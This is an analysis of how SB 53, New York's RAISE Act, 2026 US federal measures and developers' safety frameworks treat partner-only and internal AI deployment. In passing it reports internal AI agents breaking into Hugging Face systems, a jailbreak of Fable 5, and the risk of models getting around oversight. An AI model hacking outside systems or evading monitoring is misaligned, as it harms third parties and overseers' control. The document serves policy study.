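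All frontier developers must publish a basic report when they deploy a model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report on internal use, and only they face the law's civil penalties. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the computation threshold, though the number has presumably grown since.

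The revenue test works poorly for internal deployment. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train a model far above the compute threshold and use it every day without owing the state a framework or summaries. Such a laboratory is also the kind of developer most likely to keep its models in-house.

SB 53 leaves a smaller gap during training. It covers the developer from the start of a training run, but the model only becomes a frontier model once its training passes 10^26 operations. Staff could be using an early version before then.

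Partners generally have no duties of their own. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only use, license or host someone else's model are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, and SB 53's nearly identical definition leads to the same result.

### What "deploy" means

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The definition doesn't mention the public, payment or a minimum number of users. Giving one bank API access therefore counts as deployment, and the developer must publish a transparency report by the time the bank gets access.

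The report must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can meet these requirements with a system card that contains all this information.

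The public report on a partner-only model is valuable even to people who can't use the model, because a cyberattack by a partner's agent could harm them. But the developer doesn't have to name its partners or say how many it has. The words "generally applicable" may also let it leave out special terms, such as an agreement to switch off a filter for one customer.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, described transparency reports as covering only models "that have been released". A developer could cite this as evidence that lawmakers meant public release. The argument is weak because the law's definition of "deploy" requires only that a model be made available to a third party.

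SB 53 is less clear about affiliates and modified models. It counts affiliates' revenue but doesn't specify whether an affiliate is a third party, so a developer that supplies only a sister company could argue that it hasn't deployed anything. A new report is due for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but developers set their own criteria for what is substantial. If a developer publishes a report on a public model and later gives partners a version without the cyber safeguards, it might not have to publish a second report under loose criteria, even though the first assessed a model that refuses the most dangerous requests.

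SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If an agency's contract required secrecy about a model, the developer might not have to publish a report on that model. The RAISE Act has no equivalent exception.

### Could a research preview be exempt?

Giving a third party access to a model does not count as deployment if the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The committee's summary of the definition leaves out this exclusion, so it does not help interpret "primary".

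Calling a release a research preview shouldn't be enough, because the developer's reason for giving access matters, not the label. The evaluation also has to be of the model, and a partner that uses the model to look for flaws in its own software is evaluating the software rather than the model.

For this reason, Project Glasswing fits the exclusion badly. Anthropic surely learned about Mythos Preview from its partners, but that was not its main reason for supplying them. As under the EU AI Act, Google has a better case for its 13-day trial of Gemini 4 Argon, because it was seeking the testers' feedback. Google also kept other people out to prevent misuse by hackers, but that was not its reason for giving the experts access.

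In a disputed case, the contract would be useful evidence. A partner that must send back test results and can't use the model's output in its business looks like an evaluator. A partner's purpose can also change. If a bank tests a model for six weeks and then makes it part of its normal security work, the developer has at some point deployed the model, and the transparency report is due by that point.

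Giving an outsider access to evaluate a model may also trigger neither set of duties. It isn't deployment, and it may not be "internal use", which SB 53 doesn't define. Partners already had access to Mythos 5 when AISI tested it in July 2026. But if AISI had been the only outsider with access, Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to publish a transparency report, and could have argued that its summaries to the state needn't cover the test.

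### Duties on internal use

A large developer's framework must cover internal use in several ways. It must describe how the developer:

- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering

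These requirements apply whether or not the developer plans to release the model, which makes SB 53 clearer than the EU AI Act on this point.

The California Legislature did not define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff using the model, the amount of computation they use, how long they use it or the model's permissions. Five thousand employees using a model to summarise meetings is extensive use in one sense, but twenty researchers who let thousands of agents change training code probably create more risk. The developer can choose a definition in its framework, and a narrow one would delay the review. Internal use can also spread gradually from team to team without anyone formally deciding to make it extensive.

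Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing, which doesn't require the office's agreement. The committee considered these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, when no transparency report is due.

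### What the state doesn't see

SB 53 lets developers decide how much detail to include in their internal-use summaries. It lists what a transparency report must contain, but has no such list for these summaries. It doesn't require developers to attach test results, logs or the full assessment, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to ask for them. The phrase "any assessment" also suggests that a developer with no new assessment in a given quarter has nothing to send. How often a developer must assess its models depends largely on its own framework.

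Few people will read the summaries. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to the summaries. The office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention internal-use summaries. The office's annual public report, which starts in 2027, covers only incidents.

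The bill was stricter before it was amended in September 2025. According to the committee, the amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It is reasonable to keep the assessments from the public, since a detailed account of how a model evades monitoring could help attackers, but that doesn't explain why the state should get only a summary.

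Developers can also redact the documents they publish, including frameworks and transparency reports, where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original text for five years. Most of the interesting information about a partner-only cyber model could plausibly be redacted on one of these grounds. The right to redact doesn't extend to the confidential summaries, but developers have little need for it there because they write the summaries themselves.

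### Binding promises, small penalties

A large developer must comply with its own framework. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, Kodama and Chen (2026) stress that this makes the framework's commitments legally binding. If a developer promises to test every model before its engineers use it widely, skipping the test is a violation even if nobody outside the company can use the model.

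The drawback is that vague promises are safer for developers than precise ones. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but doesn't set standards for them, so it is much harder to show that a developer broke a commitment to "appropriate" monitoring than a commitment to review every agent's actions within an hour. Developers can also change their frameworks, and have 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. It is unclear whether a developer could follow a looser rule during those 30 days or whether the published version still binds it.

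SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of a year's sales, whereas the EU's maximum is 3%. Penalties for several violations could add up, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. It also has no equivalent of the EU's power to restrict or withdraw a model.

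The penalties also apply to false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This could matter more for restricted models than for public ones, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about restricted models.

### How New York's law differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53, including the thresholds, the definition of "deploy" and the word "extensively", which it also leaves undefined.

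New York's most visible addition is registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it every two years. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the state publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Because the statement identifies companies and not models, it won't reveal an unreleased model. But developers must also share the cost of the office in the Department of Financial Services that enforces the law, which should give the office a budget.

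New York's law is stricter than California's in other ways:

- A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic.
- The office must agree to any alternative to quarterly internal-use summaries.
- The office can share those summaries with other government bodies.
- Penalties rise to $3 million for each violation after the first.
- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

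The office can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements. This may be the most useful difference, because the office could try to settle what counts as extensive use, or what a summary must contain, without waiting for a new law.

New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model used only by a company's own staff could be "operating" there, so the text is broader than Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the law as applying to developers that make their models available in New York. SB 53 has no such clause, though this makes little practical difference for developers based in California.

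### One model under both laws

Suppose the Californian developer from the earlier example, which supplies twelve American firms including a New York bank, trained its model with more than 10^26 operations, has revenue above $500 million and has no other frontier models. The bank's engineers in Manhattan and the developer's own staff in San Francisco use the model. The developer then cancels all twelve contracts and keeps the model for its staff. The table shows its duties before and after the cancellation, once the RAISE Act is in force.

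| Duty | Partner-only, with some in-house use | Internal-only, in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| **Public transparency report** | California and New York | Neither |
| **Published framework** | California and New York | California |
| **Summaries of internal-use risk** | California and New York | California |
| **Disclosure statement** | New York | None |
| **Maximum penalty per violation** | California: $1 million. New York: $1 million, then $3 million | California: $1 million |

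If the developer had never supplied the model to anyone, the public might not know it existed. The framework would describe how the developer manages its frontier models in general, and the Office of Emergency Services would get the developer's confidential summaries, but neither the framework nor the summaries have to name this model.

New York's duties could apply again if the developer let its employees in Manhattan use the model, because the model would then arguably be operating partly in the state. Even so, the developer would not have to produce a transparency report unless it supplied the model to a third party, and employees are not third parties.

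### Enforcement and attempts at amendment

The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned an ordinary product, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog claimed OpenAI had violated the law with the model, and that OpenAI disputed the claim.

California said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the local news site Mission Local. The law didn't cover the related incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. Most of the incidents on SB 53's list require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in caused none of these. The models were internal, but that did not exempt them, because the duty to report incidents applies to every frontier model.

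California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53's penalty section. Those older laws let him ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

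The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 has rules against similar conduct, but its compliance rule covers a company's published framework, which may not include internal policies. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. If they are accurate, summaries whose length companies choose themselves may reveal little, since a subpoena is a much stronger tool.

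In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but it would not require developers to publish anything about models they use only in-house.

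The request came in the last days of the legislative session, which ended with the Governor's September 30 signing deadline, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to ensure. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York.

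SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department could propose replacing the revenue test with one that covers well-funded laboratories without products. The required review doesn't cover the definition of "deploy" or the meaning of extensive internal use.

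## What has the US federal government required?

The US government has acted to limit who can use some frontier models, but it has imposed almost no safety duties on their developers. In June 2026, the Trump administration announced a voluntary review of powerful models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third. The only known federal duties to look for misuse and report it are commitments that Anthropic made to restore access to its models, and they bind no other developer.

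### The executive order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access to the model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will also get early access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

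The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. Because that period is tied to partner release, the order fits partner-only deployment better than rules that depend on public release. For example, a developer that wants to supply a bank on May 1 could give the government access from April 1. A model that will never leave the company has no partner release date, although its developer could still ask whether the order covers it. The test measures only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model whose main danger is in biology or automating AI research.

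The order cites the President's general authority but no particular statute. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that a voluntary programme doesn't need a statute, but a permit system would.

### The export-control directive of June 12

Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the government's records, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

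The directive's legal basis was export control, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The directive would have stopped both a French engineer at a Manhattan bank and a French researcher at Anthropic from using Mythos 5. It is the only June measure known to have restricted internal deployment, though it restricted staff based on their nationality rather than what they were doing with the model.

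According to Anthropic, the directive did not affect access to any of its other models, so Project Glasswing's partners, including those outside the United States, could keep using the older Mythos Preview throughout. The government's reasoning is hard to follow, because foreign partners kept a powerful model with fewer safeguards than Fable while Anthropic's American customers lost Fable.

The government was apparently concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had found one for Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A serious jailbreak would be a good reason to act, because anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have Mythos 5's ability to attack software.

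Anthropic replied that this technique was narrow and essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, the demonstration was weak evidence that Fable would help a serious attacker. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published the directive or its evidence.

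Lawyers also disagree about whether export law extends this far. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the legal authority as plausible but the facts as unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that existing rules don't favour the Commerce Department, because "theoretical or potential access" to technology doesn't count as releasing it. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run but people can't read. A customer who prompts a hosted model doesn't receive even the object code, because the model stays on the developer's servers.

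The department could reply that access is enough, because a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers, as Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do. That argument applies to a laboratory sending huge numbers of questions, but not to a bank's engineer checking code. The department would have a better case about Anthropic's foreign employees if they had access to the weights.

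### From limited access to general release

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, citing security concerns, had asked OpenAI to supply GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The administration is not known to have claimed any legal power to require the restriction.

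OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. If OpenAI only reported its choices, it still decided which companies got access.

In the same post, OpenAI objected to making this sort of process "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company accepted the limits as the surest way to a broad release within weeks. Its objection suits its commercial interests but is also fair, since 20 companies are a tiny share of the organisations that need to defend themselves.

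OpenAI's results gave the government some reason for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in phases partly because it was uncertain about the model's abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had still planned an open launch until the government intervened.

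Also on June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fortune reported that the department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Protect Democracy notes that the government has not disclosed which organisations it chose or what criteria it used.

The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models or to give foreign nationals in the United States access to them. Access to Fable 5 began returning worldwide on July 1.

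Mythos 5 came back more slowly. MLex reported that Anthropic had clearance to release it to US organisations, and ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that the company was still working with the government to extend access beyond an approved group. The formal controls had ended, but the government still influenced who could use the model. GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, after 13 days.

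### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on White House meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models.

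Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This may make testing more realistic, because the government sees nearly the finished product. But by then a company's staff may have been using the model for months, and a model that only partners will get has no obvious review date.

During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access is limited. Axios does not specify whether these are the government's employees or the developer's. Limiting the developer's employees would make the framework a temporary limit on internal deployment, whereas limiting the government's would only protect the developer's property while officials test the model.

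Protect Democracy asked for the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government agreed in September to produce key documents, but then declined to do so, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, it sent only a list of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what the list contains:

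- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31
- a draft executive order from May, with discussion of the government's legal authority
- 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model

The government cited national security as one reason for withholding the framework, using an exemption that protects classified information. In August, however, a White House official had suggested that the framework was unclassified, saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Parts of it may have been classified later, but the government has not explained the discrepancy.

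As of early November, the government had not disclosed which companies take part, which models the framework covers, how it chooses trusted partners or what legal authority it relies on. It was also unclear whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons for secrecy.

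### Is this a licensing system?

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that companies need permission in practice even though no law requires it. Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single step creates a licence, but together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its best models within hours. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that the order had created an approval system.

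The administration rejects this description. When the limits on GPT-5.6 ended, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official cited the executive order, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

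That disclaimer limits only what officials can do under one section of the order. Another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department's power over Anthropic came from export law, so the order did not block it. A company deciding whether to refuse a "voluntary" request has to consider that power too.

The 28 messages also support Conner. They run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were still clearing partners two months after the White House said no permission was necessary. The government says the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials appear to have approved particular customers, but without the messages themselves it is hard to know whether they ever turned anyone down.

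"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of the arrangement for the models that worry the government most. The arrangement lacks the protections of an ordinary licensing system, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that Congress created the power by statute and the process was transparent and fair. Conner makes a similar case for legislation, and members of Congress have introduced bills.

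### Control over access is not a safety duty

Limiting who receives a model can keep it away from dangerous users, but it doesn't require the developer to monitor approved users, report problems, or compensate people who are harmed. The table compares the federal measures on access limits and on these three duties.

| Measure | Legal basis | Who could use the model | Known safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
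| **Executive order, June 2** | President's general authority | Developers can choose partners with the government | None |
| **Directive, June 12** | Export controls | No foreign nationals; in practice, no customers | None |
| **GPT-5.6 request, June 25** | None known | About 20 companies | None |
| **Mythos 5 letter, June 26** | Export controls | A small approved group | None |
| **Letter lifting controls, June 30** | Export controls | No export licence needed | Anthropic's commitments on security risks and reporting |
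| **Framework, July 31** | Undisclosed | Partners the government clears | Secure storage and access logs during review; the rest is undisclosed |

Anthropic's commitments come closest to real duties. DW, citing a letter that Reuters saw, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no standard for other developers. The Commerce Department can reimpose controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or "should circumstances change", but the letter doesn't define what would count. None of the reported commitments would compensate victims.

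A list of approved customers could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the attack resulted from OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in those tests while the government was deciding which companies could use Sol. Afterwards, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from AI companies had not been enough, and called for mandatory incident reporting and more visibility into internal deployment.

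### Federal testing agreements

The government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, but this testing is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do so later, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that prefers this arrangement to new regulation. Under the executive order, the NSA decides which models are covered, while CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only one of several bodies consulted.

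The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* quotes the original agreements as giving the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The agreements therefore don't clearly cover a model without a public release, whether it stays in-house or, like Mythos Preview, goes only to partners. A developer can still volunteer either kind of model, and "major new models" could be read to include both, but the quoted wording doesn't require a developer to hand over a model that stays in-house.

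The government has since tried to influence internal work more directly. In early December, the NSA reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. That request concerned the companies' own use of their models, whether or not they release them.

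## What do the developers' own safety policies promise?

The leading developers have promised some things that no US law requires, including halting work on a model that becomes too dangerous. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has separate rules for supplying a model only to partners. OpenAI promises to assess a powerful new agent before deploying it internally. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model, but may publish it after staff have started using the model.

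### What triggers an assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models, along with any internal model that Anthropic believes could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either by acting against the company's intentions or by automating research. It automatically covers any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company.

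Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so staff could use the model for months before the 30 days begin.

This policy doesn't clearly cover partner-only models. Anthropic doesn't define "publicly deployed", and a model supplied to 50 chosen companies is neither public nor purely internal. Anthropic's own staff would normally use such a model too, so the internal trigger might apply. But that trigger covers only misalignment and automated research, so it wouldn't apply to a model whose main danger is misuse by a partner's employee.

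OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy "externally", including to partners. It also covers agents used only in-house if they substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI must test a covered model before deploying it and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model can require a new assessment, and switching off a filter for partners would presumably qualify.

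OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat.

Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating always requires stronger security, but only a High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A model that greatly speeds up AI research needs only the security controls, even though staff may well rely on it most. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to internal misalignment but objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

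In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework beyond external launches to cover large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI-research abilities. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the predecessor of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, was stricter about access and limited a model rated High risk to the core research team until Meta had reduced the risk. That would have ruled out sharing the model with partners in the meantime.

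| Developer and version | What triggers an assessment | Thresholds for internal use | Who decides | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, July 2026 | Public deployment of a significantly more capable model; internal use with significantly greater risks; regular reports. No trigger for partner access | Misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Redacted Risk Reports; analyses of some individual models |
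| **OpenAI**, April 2025 | External deployment, including to partners; major new internal agents; training, if OpenAI forecasts severe risk | High in cybersecurity, for large-scale use; Critical in any area, even during development | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Results and reasoning for "major deployments" |
| **Google DeepMind**, September 2025 | External launch; large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI-research abilities | Advanced AI-research abilities | An internal governance body | Google aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
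| **Meta**, February 2025 (since replaced) | Planned release | High: core research team only. Critical: development stops | A leadership team | Model cards and research papers |

### The Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages on April 7, 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. The card was the company's first for a model it had not made generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records two important decisions, one about internal use and one about release.

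Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, mainly to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. After the model passed, staff got an early version on February 24, and the public learned of this six weeks later.

A day is a short time to test a model for behaviour that may be rare, and the card describes problems that Anthropic found in its own safety processes after internal use began. Still, a short check before wide use is better than a long one afterwards. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't require such a review before staff get a new model, but Anthropic does cover the review in its regular reporting. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on review before internal deployment and on how it covers unreleased models.

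The second decision was to give the model only to partners, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity. Anthropic states in a footnote to the card that this decision did not stem from its policy. The policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None of them covers cyberattacks, the danger this decision concerned.

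Anthropic concluded that catastrophic harm from the risks the policy covers remained unlikely. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but was less confident of this than for any previous model. These admissions help outsiders see where the company's case is weakest.

Anthropic had to publish something about the model, but the card's length and most of its detail were the company's choice. Its policy at the time required a discussion of how a newly released, significantly more capable model changed the latest risk analysis, and allowed that discussion to appear "in our System Card or elsewhere". SB 53 also requires a short public report once partners have access. Anthropic described the card as important for learning about the model while the company prepared the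 next generation for general release. It has continued to publish cards for later partner-only models, including Mythos 5.2.

### What came out with GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected companies, it published some results from cyber tests. In its framework, OpenAI promises public information for "major deployments" but doesn't define the term. Supplying about 20 companies might not count as major, even though OpenAI would have had to assess the model first. OpenAI has therefore committed more firmly to testing a partner-only model than to publishing the results.

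Google publicly explained why it was restricting Gemini 4 Argon. To judge whether the testers could use the model safely, outsiders would also need the test results and a description of the safeguards on the testers' version.

A delay in publication also matters more when the restriction lasts longer. If a company published its full assessment only at general release, outsiders would have waited 13 days for the GPT-5.6 or Argon assessment, and the wait for the Mythos Preview assessment would have had no end date.

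OpenAI later disclosed more about a model that nobody outside the company could use. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Both posts came before the model's release, and OpenAI's framework did not clearly require either.

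### What happened when the thresholds arrived

The strictest promise in OpenAI's framework is to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Astra was the first real test of that promise. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

OpenAI did not update the framework in time. On August 18, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. By then it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security, while a significant number of other tasks waited for safer environments.

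OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because the new security rules were the safeguards it had promised to specify. It also slowed down, which was a considerable sacrifice. But the framework contained no Critical standard for outsiders to compare those rules against. OpenAI wrote the standard while already developing the model, and also judged whether the model met it.

OpenAI has since moved towards earlier checks. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The requirement would cover even a model that never leaves the company. A full safety case is a detailed argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to formalize the new practices.

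Anthropic's policy treats automated research as dangerous once it plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told US financial regulators on November 10 that it had met this threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

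Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, but together they make it hard to tell which duties now apply. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, Anthropic could argue that the review requirement doesn't apply yet.

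Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop development either. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current version requires delay mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case for safety, or when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched.

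On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause doesn't by itself prevent a company from supplying new models to partners or using them in-house. It could increase the share of advanced AI work that happens without public users.

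### Rules that companies write and check themselves

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Many of the changes were clarifications, and some strengthened oversight. In April, for example, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Other changes affected important limits. The July version narrowed the automated-research threshold to exclude cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant. Anthropic said the threshold should capture the start of runaway improvement. That aim is sensible, but the company redefined the threshold about four months before announcing that it had met it.

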